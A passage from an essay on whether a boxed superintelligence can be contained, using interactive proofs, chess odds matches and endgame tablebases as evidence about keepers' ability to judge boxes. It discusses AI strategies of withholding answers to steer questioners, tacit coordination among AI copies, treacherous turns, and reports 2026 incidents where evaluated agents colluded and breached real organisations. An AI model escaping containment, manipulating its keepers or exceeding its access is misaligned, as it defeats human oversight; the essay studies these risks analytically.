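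The checker then has to confirm that no shorter answer exists, which can be much harder than confirming that an answer is correct. In Christiano's scheme, separate genies answer a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a proof of a certain length, and whether there is one that begins with 0. The filter reports yes only if the genie gives it a suitable proof, so it reports no both when there is no proof and when the genie withholds one. The genies could therefore steer the final answer by choosing when to withhold a proof.

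Yudkowsky objected that the genies might coordinate in this way without communicating, by predicting what the others would do. Christiano replied that a genie has no reason to sacrifice itself for the others if it cares more about its own reward than about anything they could achieve. He may be right, but the scheme then depends on the genies' motives.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* offers a way around this, using a computer science result about interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The checker makes random choices that the prover can't see, which lets it catch false claims with very high probability, including claims that something doesn't exist. The AI then has to prove a "no" just as it has to prove a "yes", so people can tell a refusal from a real negative answer. The post notes that the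 extra work for the AI might be too great for the method to be useful.

If it were practical, it would greatly reduce an AI's options when people ask it one question a day for a year. Suppose people choose all 365 questions in advance, release each answer at a fixed time, and switch the AI off for good the first time it fails to answer. The AI can then fail on the first day, on the second day and so on, or not at all, which gives it 366 options instead of 2^365.

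The restriction on choosing new questions matters because, if people reacted to each failure by asking something else, the AI could withhold answers until they asked the questions it preferred, and so guide them towards its own plan. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests committing in advance to a strategy for choosing questions, but says this could severely handicap people who don't yet know what they will need.

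The questions must also have a precise mathematical form. According to the post, an AI limited in this way could clearly find proofs and design software and hardware to a specification, which would be very valuable but probably not enough to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. A design for molecular machines might be enough, but only if people could first specify mathematically what the machines should do. If they left out something important, the design could be harmful even though the AI had no choice about it.

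Gillen also objects that a boxed AI would not much speed up research that nobody can specify so precisely, because people must do a great deal of work to tell good research from research that the AI has learned to make look good. Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful about limited systems. He suggests that an AI skilled at one kind of science, but not at hacking or persuasion, could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general one and much less dangerous. Its reports would still be far too long for anyone to vet every possible version, so people would have to read the one they got and judge whether to act on it.

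## Whether the weaker side can win from a winning position

When people judge an AI's outputs one at a time, a strong position keeps them safe only if they can avoid throwing it away against an opponent much better than they are at finding mistakes. Chess players face the same problem in odds games, where the stronger player starts with some pieces missing to make the game more even. People had played more than a million games against Leela's odds programs by December 2025, according to *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a report from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source project behind the programs. No other contest offers as much data on how large an advantage makes up for a given difference in skill.

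### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023, titotal tried to find the handicap at which an ordinary player could beat Stockfish. They played on Lichess against the site's strongest Stockfish setting, which gave the engine one second per move. Without a handicap, a player with titotal's rating of about 1100 would have had almost no chance.

| Pieces missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's win rate |
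|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 90% |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% |
| Rook | About 50 | 2% |

titotal also tried a few games at knight odds and lost them all. Four games are too few to establish a 50% win rate, but the difference between queen odds and rook odds is clear. By the Elo formula, someone who beats Stockfish nine times in ten is playing like a person rated about 3900, which is far above any human.

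titotal's method was to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. At queen odds, titotal began with 39 points against 30, which is 30% more. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the score would be 27 to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces with which to set traps. An extra rook was harder to use because rooks start in the corners and usually matter late in the game. By the time titotal's rook came into play, Stockfish had often won back most of the lead.

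titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. On Miles's view, there was no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because the amateur should expect to lose. titotal replied that the same reasoning would make it obvious that Stockfish could win without its queen, which it couldn't. They concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too great for intelligence to overcome, and that people might face a rogue AI with such an advantage if they discovered it early. They admitted that the experiment says very little about how large the advantage would have to be.

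### Programs that expect mistakes

The experiment's main weakness is that Stockfish is poorly suited to playing with a handicap. It picks the move that does best against the best reply, which is sensible against an opponent of similar strength. But in a theoretically lost position every move loses to correct play, so a search that assumes correct play does little to favor the move that is hardest to answer.

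Suppose a chess program playing a human without its queen has two moves to choose from. One is quiet and loses slowly unless the human blunders badly, which would happen only 5% of the time. The other sets a trap that 40% of people would fall into, but the one reply that escapes it wins for the human almost immediately. A program that assumes its opponent will find the correct reply rejects the trap because it leads to a quicker defeat. A program that expects its opponent to play like a person sets the trap, and wins 40% of the time instead of 5%.

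Leela's developers built programs of the second kind. They first used ordinary versions of Leela with a setting called "contempt", which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that this worked badly when several pieces were missing, and worst when they were bishops, because the network played as though the bishops were still there. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the solution, which was to train a network on knight-odds games against another program that imitated strong human play.

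Researchers have built such imitators by training networks to predict what people will do. Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess* describes Maia, a set of nine networks trained on human games to make the most human-like move at ratings from 1100 to 1900. Leela's imitation opponent played like a grandmaster at the smaller odds and like a master at queen odds, according to a post in the forum discussion *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

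The way a program searches also matters. An ordinary search mostly examines the replies that turn out best for the opponent. The longer it runs, the closer its simulated opponent comes to perfect play, and the less likely any trap seems to work. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) instead froze the simulated opponent's choices after a fixed number of visits to a position, so that it keeps making mistakes while the program searches more deeply for its own best moves. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent.

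| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more search time eventually made the program worse at winning from a lost position, but with Joshi's method it kept improving. The method gained Leela's odds programs about 150 Elo points against people online.

Even before this change, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated its queen-odds program's rating at 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time the human had. titotal was rated 1600 in slower games on Lichess. If the project was also using Lichess ratings, as seems likely, titotal's expected score against a 2000-rated opponent would be about 9%, compared with the 90% they had scored against Stockfish with the same extra queen.

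### Grandmasters with an extra knight

In April 2020, the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, a program rated about 900 points above him, which started each game without a knight. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon recalls giving the knight back almost immediately in the first game and losing badly. He then won the other five. He found that he did best by simplifying the position whenever he could, even when this meant giving up a pawn to exchange queens or choosing a move that wasn't objectively the strongest. On the second day he blocked the centre with pawns, which left Komodo few chances for tactics.

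Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Doggers, in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, reports that Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster on the Komodo team, concluded that a full knight was too large a handicap at that speed. Kaufman later helped develop Leela's odds programs, and later matches at the same handicap had very different results.

| Date | Human player | Program | Human's time | Human's wins, draws and losses |
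|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon | Komodo | 15 min + 10 s a move | 5, 0, 1 |
| March 2024 | David Navara | Leela with contempt | Various fast games | 6, 2, 2 |
| By November 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Leela's odds network | 15 min + 10 s | 2, 2, 14 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Leela's odds network | Various fast games | 1, 7, 6 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Leela's odds network | 60 min + 30 s | 2, 5, 1 |
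| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Leela's odds network | 3 min + 2 s | 0, 1, 8 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela's odds network | 3 min + 2 s | 1, 2, 13 |

The results for Navara and Liang come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), which attributes the improvement between their matches to the specialised network. Lenderman's unofficial match, reported by Marcogio9, is the most useful comparison with Smerdon's because both grandmasters had an extra knight and the same amount of time. Being a knight down almost certainly loses in theory, which was as true in 2024 as in 2020, but Leela was much better than Smerdon's opponent at getting a grandmaster to make mistakes.

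Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* quotes an account of Nakamura's match, in which he won the first game and later lost ten in a row. He had planned to play three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 games against the same version of Leela without winning any.

Before Smerdon's match, about three-quarters of forecasters overestimated Komodo, expecting it to win easily. Smerdon noticed that very few predicted a close result, and suggested that most people had considered either the knight or the difference in strength and ignored the other. Anyone who then relied on Smerdon's victory to predict Lenderman's match would have underestimated the program Lenderman faced.

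### Larger handicaps

Nakamura then tried rook odds at the same speed. He lost 9.5 to 4.5, with two wins, five draws and seven losses (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He also moved first, as White, in eight of the 14 games. According to Kaufman, Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose.

Blitz, as players call games this fast, gives people very little time to avoid traps. A tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a stricter test, giving each human player 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The organisers offered prizes for wins and draws so that people would take the games seriously, and they ruled out cheating. Leela played at blitz speed, running up to 12 games at once on a single home computer. Leela Chess Zero reports that the program won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5.

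The people with the extra rook had an average FIDE rating of 2166, so they were strong club players and masters, below the world elite. Leela performed at a rating of 2321 against them. Most of its wins came from complications that a master could usually work out with enough time, and few came from obvious blunders. The five people who won found clever ways to simplify into winning endings.

All five wins had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, while some people lost with 90 to 92%. Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces a player's chances of winning, so someone who starts with an extra rook and keeps that advantage will score highly even if many of their moves weren't the best available. The scores therefore exaggerate how hard it was to win. They do show that the winners could make few serious errors, since Leela typically reduced its disadvantage little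 by little until one mistake made the game close.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a test with an even larger handicap. Leela played without its queen, and its opponents played without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a high enough blitz rating to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. At first most people played with three minutes each and no extra time per move, and Leela scored over 86% against the strongest of them. Kaufman then added one second per move. Grandmasters, international masters (the next title down) and one other master played more than 400 games with the extra second. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25.

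All these results are from people who agreed to serious matches. For *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen downloaded ordinary users' Lichess games against Leela at 14 handicaps, from two knights up to a queen and two rooks, and sorted them by the human's rating and time limit. The graphs show Leela often overcoming huge disadvantages, but Gillen thinks they overstate its strength for two reasons. People who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than they normally would.

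A reader added that the games don't affect anyone's rating and Leela always accepts a rematch, so people may resign early. In one group of ratings, a single user who had played more than a thousand games distorted the result. Gillen guesses that these effects inflate the estimates of Leela's strength by a couple of hundred points. If the project's own figures for queen odds were 200 points too high, titotal's expected score against the bottom of the range would rise from 9% to about 24%, still far below 90%.

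### What still helps the weaker side

titotal's general conclusion survives all this, because Leela also loses when the handicap is large enough. Leela Chess Zero estimates that each additional point of missing material costs the program about 70 Elo points, and even a novice has beaten it when it started without its bishops and knights. What changed was the size of the advantage a person needs. titotal measured it against a program that wasn't looking for human mistakes, so the measurement was too low for one that was.

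Extra material also helps a strong player more than a weak one. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight makes up for a rating gap of about 1,000 points when the weaker player is around international master strength, but only about 50 points when the weaker player is an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose the advantage within a few moves. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even with an extra queen.

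Games between programs suggest the opposite. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had Stockfish play itself with different pieces missing and found that a missing piece hurt versions that looked only a few moves ahead more than those that looked further. However, Hintze had to fit several curves to convert the results into ratings, and a program that looks two moves ahead doesn't make the same mistakes as a child, so Kaufman's estimate is probably the better guide to people.

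Simplifying by exchanging equal pieces helps the weaker side because it makes the remaining advantage proportionally larger and leaves fewer difficult decisions. Suppose one serious error loses a winning position, and a player avoids such errors on 99% of moves. The chance of getting through 20 moves safely is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Over 70 moves, it falls to about 49%. In the queen-for-knight challenge, people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela.

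A stronger player who is behind therefore has good reason to keep pieces on the board and make the game last. One participant in the discussion of Nakamura's match thought that Leela's habit of avoiding exchanges worked only because humans are easily tricked. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4 against any opponent. Blocked positions can help either side. Smerdon used them to restrict Komodo's play, but in the 2026 challenge Leela often aimed for them because its opponents couldn't see how to make progress without giving material back.

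Thinking time may matter most. In a 60-move game, three minutes plus two seconds a move gives a player five seconds per move, while ninety minutes plus 30 seconds a move gives two minutes, or 24 times as long. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, whose FIDE rating was 2473, won his knight-odds match with an hour for each game. Blass (2025) quotes Kaufman's report of the match in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. In the same discussion, Kaufman announced that Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had just lost by 8.5 to 0.5 at three minutes.

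Kaufman estimated the effect at rook odds by comparing the Jerusalem games with 59 games Leela played against players in the world's top 50, mostly at three minutes plus two seconds. Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones, a difference of about 600 points. The comparison is rough, because different people played at each speed and many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably better than their ratings. But if both the comparison and the figure of 70 points per unit of material are approximately right, the extra time helped a strong human almost as much as an extra queen would.

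However, only the humans used that time. Leela took about a second per move in Benjamin's match, and after the first day its operators allowed it 50% more search. Benjamin had won the first two games, but he won none of the last five and lost one of them. Kaufman said this might have been a coincidence. Joshi's results suggest that Leela would gain from thinking for much longer, so the 600 points might not remain if both sides used the full two hours. An AI in a box could also use the extra time, because it could keep thinking while its keepers studied its last message.

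### How far chess is like a box

titotal accepts that the real world favours the more intelligent side in ways that chess doesn't, because it has secret information, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies. A real box may not be a closed game either. One of titotal's readers objected that a superintelligence wouldn't let people find out there was a fight until it was sure to win. This is a good objection to a plan that depends on catching a rogue AI early. It has less force against boxing, where the keepers impose the handicap before they switch the AI on.

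A boxed AI's handicap could also be far greater than any in these matches. Odds remove a player's material but leave most of its options. Without its queen, Leela has 21 legal first moves, one more than usual, because the king can step onto the queen's empty square. An AI that can only choose one of sixteen vetted plans is much more restricted, more like a lone king. So the matches are weak evidence about very narrow channels. They are more relevant to a box that lets the AI write whatever it likes for people to evaluate, since the AI then has many ways to make their decisions difficult.

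A keeper also has an easier task than Nakamura had, because the keeper only needs to keep the AI in, so a draw would count as success. At rook odds in Jerusalem, the humans avoided defeat in 13 of 31 games. Participants in the 2026 challenge found draws fairly easy to get, since Leela would generally allow the position to repeat when it was still far behind. This probably overstates how easily a keeper could draw, because a draw is worth half a point to Leela, while an AI trying to escape would gain nothing from one and would have every reason to play on.

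Leela also had far more practice than a confined AI should get. Its network learned from games against imitation humans, and its developers could see which versions did best against real ones. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a post that Gillen quotes at length, points out that an AI caught in a failed attempt will probably end up in a much worse situation, so it can't learn as easily by trial and error. This would put the AI at a disadvantage, although an AI trained on much of what people have written would already know a good deal about how they make mistakes.

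Perhaps the biggest difference is that keepers may use computers. The people in these matches could not, and the results would almost certainly have been different if they had. According to the same post that describes Leela's imitation opponents, the odds programs are best suited to playing strong humans and weak engines, which they can draw with or beat at the odds. A person with an extra knight who followed Stockfish's advice would rarely fall into a trap, because Stockfish looks for the best reply, which is what the side with the advantage needs. titotal similarly suggests that people working with a less intelligent but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one.

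For that to work, the keepers would need an adviser that reliably judged the prisoner's outputs and wasn't secretly on the prisoner's side. Chess players can trust Stockfish because it has an enormous record of results and no stake in who wins. Nobody has a comparable adviser for judging a superintelligence's research, and any adviser might have a blind spot, as the Go program KataGo did.

The human players in these matches could also count the pieces before the first move and see that they had the advantage, whereas a keeper might not know whether it has one.

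## Whether people can tell which positions are lost

The pessimist's counter-reply accepts that some positions are lost for any player, however intelligent, but holds that nobody can trust the builders of a box to identify one. A grandmaster who starts with an extra rook can see who has the advantage, whereas the builders have to work it out. They must tell a lost position from the many that only look lost, by judging that no action available to the agent would get it out. That judgment depends on skill at finding actions that work, and a far more intelligent agent is better at that than they are.

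If sound boxes were rare, even good judges could approve more flawed boxes than sound ones. Suppose only one design in 13 is sound, which was the proportion of lost positions in Bouton's list of Nim piles, and the builders approve every sound design and catch nine out of ten flawed ones. Given 13 designs, they will approve the sound one and, on average, 1.2 of the twelve flawed ones, so more than half of the boxes they approve will be flawed. These proportions are invented, and careful builders would start with designs much more likely to be sound than a random set of piles. But the example shows that builders can't rely on their confidence in a design without knowing how often people that confident are wrong.

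The strength of the counter-reply depends on how people judge that a position is lost. If they looked for a way out and didn't find one, a better searcher may still succeed. If they checked every option, as they can with the six moves in Nim, the judgement takes no ingenuity and a cleverer agent has no other moves to find. Most judgements about real systems fall somewhere in between. Chess endings are a good test of such judgements, because experts gave verdicts on them for centuries before computers worked out the answers.

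### Endings that experts misjudged

A tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every chess position with a given small number of pieces. A program builds it by backward induction, starting from every possible checkmate. Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, and Black, with only a king on c8, has to move. The black king can move only to b8 or d8, and White can then checkmate by moving the queen to b7 or d7 respectively. The table already lists the position after either king move as a win for White, so the program marks the original position as lost for Black. It then marks every position from which White could reach this one as a win for White, and continues until it finds no more wins. Any position left over is a draw.

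Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, compares earlier experts' verdicts with computed results, some his own and some from Ken Thompson. In the table below, "usually won" means that the side with more material wins from almost any normal starting position. The last column gives the most moves that side may need to checkmate or make a capture that leaves an easy win.

| Ending | Earlier verdict | Computed result | Longest win |
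|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against two bishops | Drawn, from 1634 | Usually won | 71 moves |
| Two bishops against a knight | Drawn, from 1851 | Usually won | 66 moves |
| Queen and bishop against two rooks | Drawn | Usually won | 85 moves |
| Rook and bishop against two knights | Drawn | Usually won | 223 moves |

In each of these endings, the experts thought the stronger side had no way to win, but it did. This kind of mistake should worry anyone building a box to hold a more intelligent agent. The keeper only has to stop the agent from escaping, as a defender only has to draw, so calling a box sound is like calling an ending drawn.

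Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed in 1851 that a player with a knight could draw against two bishops by setting up a fortress, an arrangement that the stronger side can't break into. Most players accepted this for more than a century, although the endgame expert John Roycroft was calling the ending "controversial or unknown" by 1972. Thompson's 1983 computation showed that the bishops win.

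Roycroft was more certain about rook and bishop against two knights, which he said was "known to be a draw". Friedrich Amelung, who edited a chess column in Riga, had studied the ending in the 1900s and concluded that the two knights had no hope, but he died in 1909, before he could make his work better known. Max Euwe, a mathematician and world chess champion, later wrote that Amelung's verdict seemed to be wrong. Stiller found that White, with the rook and bishop and the first move, wins 96% of all positions. He warns that such percentages overstate the advantage of the side to move, because in a random position it can often capture a piece at once. Even so, Amelung was right, contrary to most of the standard textbooks.

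These endings are famous because experts misjudged them, so they don't give us a general error rate. But it isn't surprising that the experts mostly mistook wins for draws. Someone who claims that an ending is won can demonstrate the win, and others can look for a better defence. Calling it drawn often means only that good players have tried and failed to win it, and they could easily miss a win that takes 223 moves.

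Sometimes experts didn't know whether a position was lost. In 1991, a game between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov reached an ending with a bishop and two knights against a rook, which is 9 points against 5 on the usual scale. They played another fifty moves and drew, but according to Stiller it was far from clear that the stronger side couldn't have won with unlimited time. His exhaustive analysis proved that it couldn't. If the position had been a box, its builders would have been right to trust it, but they would have had no good way of knowing that.

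Composers of chess problems make a related mistake. A problem is supposed to have only one solution, so its composer claims that every other first move fails. Erik Pogosyants composed one in which White wins by castling (moving the king and a rook together). A tablebase later showed that White could also win by pushing a pawn, even though Black can capture it. Pogosyants had good reason to look for other solutions, since a second one ruins a problem, and there were only a few pieces on the board.

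### Walter Browne's two attempts

Chess players have known since the eighteenth century that a queen normally beats a rook, but they underestimated how hard the win was. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* recalls a tournament in New Jersey where Thompson and his friends challenged leading players to win with the queen against his chess machine Belle, which had a tablebase for the ending. The players would say this was quite easy and then fail repeatedly.

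The best-known player to fail was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion. He started from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if each side makes fifty moves without capturing anything or moving a pawn. After 45 moves Browne saw that he wouldn't finish in time and conceded the draw. He then studied the ending and played again from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move. DavidMMIX dates this win to 1978 in *Browne v Belle* and notes that Browne spent the last 16 moves repeatedly putting Belle in zugzwang, where a player would be fine if they didn't have to move.

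Browne's win in the second game is a rare example of a person beating an opponent that defended a lost position for as long as possible. Belle looked up every move, so no intelligence, however great, could have held out longer against perfect play. But the moves that hold out longest against perfect play aren't always the ones that people find hardest to answer. A program that expected human mistakes, like those in the odds matches, might have drawn the second game too.

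Not every box would raise Browne's problem. One that relies on a missing cable doesn't require its keepers to find the right reply to anything. But if a box works only while its keepers keep making good decisions, its builders have to judge both whether good decisions exist and how hard they will be to find. Browne was right that good moves existed but misjudged the difficulty. He needed a second attempt, which the keepers of a dangerous AI might not get.

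### Wins that take 500 moves

With more pieces, an ending can take hundreds of moves to win. In 2006, Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece position, with a queen and knight against a rook, bishop and knight, in which the stronger side needs 517 moves of perfect play to reach a simpler winning position. A complete set of seven-piece tables later included a forced checkmate in 549 moves.

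Watching such a win doesn't help people much. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of Stiller's wins that take over 200 moves, and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. Stiller calls the analysis of the longest wins "fairly impenetrable". These wins come close to what Yudkowsky calls strong cognitive uncontainability, because an expert who saw the first hundred moves in advance would probably not recognise them as winning.

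That is a reason to doubt that a box will be easy to judge just because its rules are simple and fully known. The person in the eleventh century couldn't understand the air conditioner because they didn't know enough physics. Chess players know every rule that matters in a seven-piece ending and can see the whole board, but they still misjudge positions because even a few pieces can produce far more lines of play than they can follow.

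People are also bad at predicting how long perfect play can last. After the discovery of the 549-move checkmate, some experts expected that an eight-piece ending would contain a checkmate of more than 1,000 moves. The longest eight-piece win that anyone had found by 2021 took 584 moves to reach a simpler position. The experts seem to have guessed too high, although the search was far from complete.

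The fifty-move rule suggests a way to reduce the damage from such mistakes. Under the rule, a player can't complete a win that needs 517 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the game is a draw. FIDE briefly allowed 75 moves for two bishops against a knight and a few other endings after computers found the long wins, but went back to fifty in 1992. The builders of a box could similarly destroy the AI after a fixed number of messages. This would protect them from any plan that needs more messages, even one that nobody could have foreseen, but they would still have to judge whether a shorter plan exists.

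### Positions that people read correctly

People can judge some positions reliably, so the pessimist can't conclude from all this that they are hopeless at it. Everyone who has learned the basics knows that a king and bishop can't beat a lone king, because no arrangement of those three pieces is checkmate. Club players also know a slightly harder example, in which White has a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board that would promote on a dark corner square. If Black's lone king reaches that corner, the game is a draw, because the bishop can't attack the corner to drive the king out, and taking away the king's other squares produces stalemate.

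Human analysts have also got much harder endings right. Alfred Crosskill claimed in 1864 that a rook and bishop sometimes need more than fifty moves to beat a rook, and Thompson's computer confirmed it more than a century later. The Russian chess composer Aleksei Troitzky showed the same for two knights against a pawn. Both claims were about wins, which an analyst can support by giving the moves.

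In some positions, people do better than the strongest programs. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a forum post, describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but can't use them. White can move the rooks around, but Black doesn't have to capture them and can keep moving the king safely for the rest of the game. A human soon sees that it is a draw. Stockfish scores it as clearly winning for White until its search gets close enough to the fifty-move limit to find the draw. Leela does no better on such positions.

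The same post tells of two friends who spent hours on a chess puzzle. Ten moves into their calculation, they reached a position where they were a couple of pawns ahead but the opponent had a fortress, and they decided it was a draw. The engine's initial evaluation contradicted their answer, but when they stepped through its preferred moves one at a time, the evaluation changed to a draw.

One reader said this blind spot may be fairly easy to fix. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a series of test games the program plays against itself. Fortresses are rare, so detecting them hasn't improved the results enough to justify the extra code. The post's author agreed that the blind spot could probably be fixed but thought it pointed to a deeper flaw, because people can take in a position as a whole while the program adds up its evaluation piece by piece.

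Kling and Horwitz also thought they had found a fortress, but they had a weaker argument than the one for the blocked position. In the blocked position, White's pieces have no way through, and Black can ignore the only offers White can make. This covers every move White has, including moves that nobody has considered. In their position, the bishops and the knight could roam an open board, and the claim that the knight's side could hold rested largely on nobody having found a way to dislodge it. Both claims might feel equally convincing to the people making them. We can tell them apart by asking whether the argument would still work if the opponent did something unexpected.

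A misjudgement by the AI might not help the people trying to constrain it either. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* describes a position that any well-read player would recognise as a draw. A computer evaluated it as completely lost, but defended it perfectly and got the draw. An AI could also misjudge its position and still choose the right move. The post about Stockfish concludes that the program's blind spots hardly matter because it still beats everyone, and that an AI with similar gaps might still defeat people in a contest for control of the future.

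### Asking a program to judge

Builders could rely on a strong program's evaluation instead of their own judgment. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested how well this would work in chess. They had Leela choose moves in millions of endings with three or four pieces and compared its choices with a tablebase. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, and used only positions where such a mistake was possible.

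With a strong network and a search of 400 positions per move, Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece endings. In the four-piece endings it made 714 mistakes in about 20.6 million positions, or one in 29,000. Without search, the same network made a mistake about once in every 430 positions. So a program that learned by playing against itself can play almost perfectly, at least in endings this small.

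The remaining mistakes were more common in rare kinds of position. A queen usually beats a rook, so draws are rare. Without search, the network chose a losing move in 2% of the drawn positions but failed to keep the win in only 0.15% of the won ones. More generally, Haque and colleagues found that it made more mistakes at depths (roughly, distances from checkmate) that few positions in the ending had. A modest search sometimes led to a worse move. In one position the network preferred the winning move, but after searching up to 1,600 positions the program chose a move that only drew. From about 2,700 positions on, it chose the winning move again.

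This is encouraging for anyone who wants help with a familiar kind of judgement, but less so for anyone who wants to box a superintelligence, because a box that fails will probably fail in an unusual case. An adviser with an excellent average might still be wrong about the one position that matters. Haque and colleagues could find the mistakes in chess because they had the right answers to compare against.

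### How many stones from perfection

Go has no tablebase for the full board, but its players have long estimated how far they are from perfect play. People used to ask top professionals how many handicap stones they would need to beat a god of Go who never made a mistake. The traditional answer was about three, or perhaps four if their lives depended on the game.

We can roughly convert this into points. Moving first is worth about 7 points, since modern rules give the other player about that much as compensation. If losing the first move turns a lead of 7 points into a deficit of 7, a move at the start is worth about 14. A player with two stones therefore begins about 21 points ahead, and one with three stones about 35.

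Professionals have since been able to play against programs that are much closer to a perfect player. In January 2018, Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite a two-stone handicap in his favor. Informal games since then suggest that the best programs can give top professionals about two stones and still win, but usually lose if they give three. The programs aren't perfect, as KataGo's blind spot shows, so a perfect player could presumably give at least as many. The old guess of three or four stones looks quite good.

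The professionals did much worse when they had to judge a real opponent. Before playing the program AlphaGo in 2016, Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1. Professionals were also wrong about particular moves. Textbooks used to call some early corner invasions mistakes, but programs have since made them standard. So the professionals had a sensible idea of how much they were missing, but still didn't know what they were missing. A builder who accepts that a superintelligence would see more than people do is in a similar position when deciding whether it would see a way out of a particular box.

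### Boundaries that people got wrong

Even a perfect tablebase is correct only for the rules it was built with. Tablebases leave out castling because it is hardly ever possible with so few pieces. The tablebase that found a second solution to Pogosyants's problem therefore couldn't find his own, which depends on castling. White was winning anyway, so the omission didn't change the result. In another position, it could have made a correctly calculated result wrong for real chess.

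Two incidents in 2026 came from mistakes about which moves were possible, rather than about what a clever player could do with known moves. In July, agents that the AI developer OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

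At the end of the same month, another developer, Anthropic, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations.

In both incidents, the agents could do things that people believed they couldn't. A hard constraint would have removed those actions from the agents' options. The same was true of Carlsmith's contractor, Bob, who could get into the bank account all along. The incidents therefore don't show whether an agent could get out if the isolation were real, and they aren't evidence that no box would hold.

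These incidents are good evidence that people misjudge which boxes are secure. OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot of experience with these systems and were testing the systems' hacking ability, so they had reason to be careful about what the systems could reach. Systems short of superintelligence were enough to expose the mistakes. A weaker system might never have noticed the gaps, and its good record would have made the boundary look more reliable than it was.

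However, we can't calculate a failure rate from two incidents without knowing how many evaluations contained their systems. A configuration error also differs from a 223-move win because someone far less clever than the AI may be able to find it by inspecting the system. And systems given hacking tools and tasks have far more options than one that can only choose among sixteen plans. The incidents are a strong reason to check boundaries independently before relying on them, but a weaker reason to think that no amount of checking would be enough.

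### Danaher's objection

The philosopher John Danaher argues that appeals to what a superintelligence might be able to do can prove too much. In *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he discusses Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. If an AI might be doing this, its good behaviour in tests is only weak evidence that it is safe.

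Danaher compares this to the sceptical theists' argument about God's reasons for permitting evil. Critics of sceptical theism reply that if God may have reasons beyond our understanding for permitting any evil, he may also have such reasons for deceiving us, and then it is hard to see how we could trust anything we believe about him, or perhaps about the world. Similarly, if an AI may have plans and abilities that we can't detect, we couldn't learn much about it from any test. This would apply to the AI systems people already use as well as to future ones.

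Danaher thinks this could be a *reductio ad absurdum*, which shows that an argument must be wrong because it leads to an absurd conclusion. Or it could be a further reason to share the pessimists' fears, since an AI that nobody can learn anything about is frightening to build. He suggests that people in this debate need to be clearer about what sort of possibility should count as a serious risk.

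A boxing pessimist can accept this objection if they claim only that nobody can be confident the box will hold. If all evidence about the AI is unreliable, that claim is true. Sceptical theists are in a different position because they want to go on believing in God, so it is a problem for them if their argument undermines the evidence for their own beliefs. The objection is much more damaging to a pessimist who makes the stronger claim that the AI will get out, since that prediction needs evidence about what the AI can do just as much as the prediction that the box will hold.

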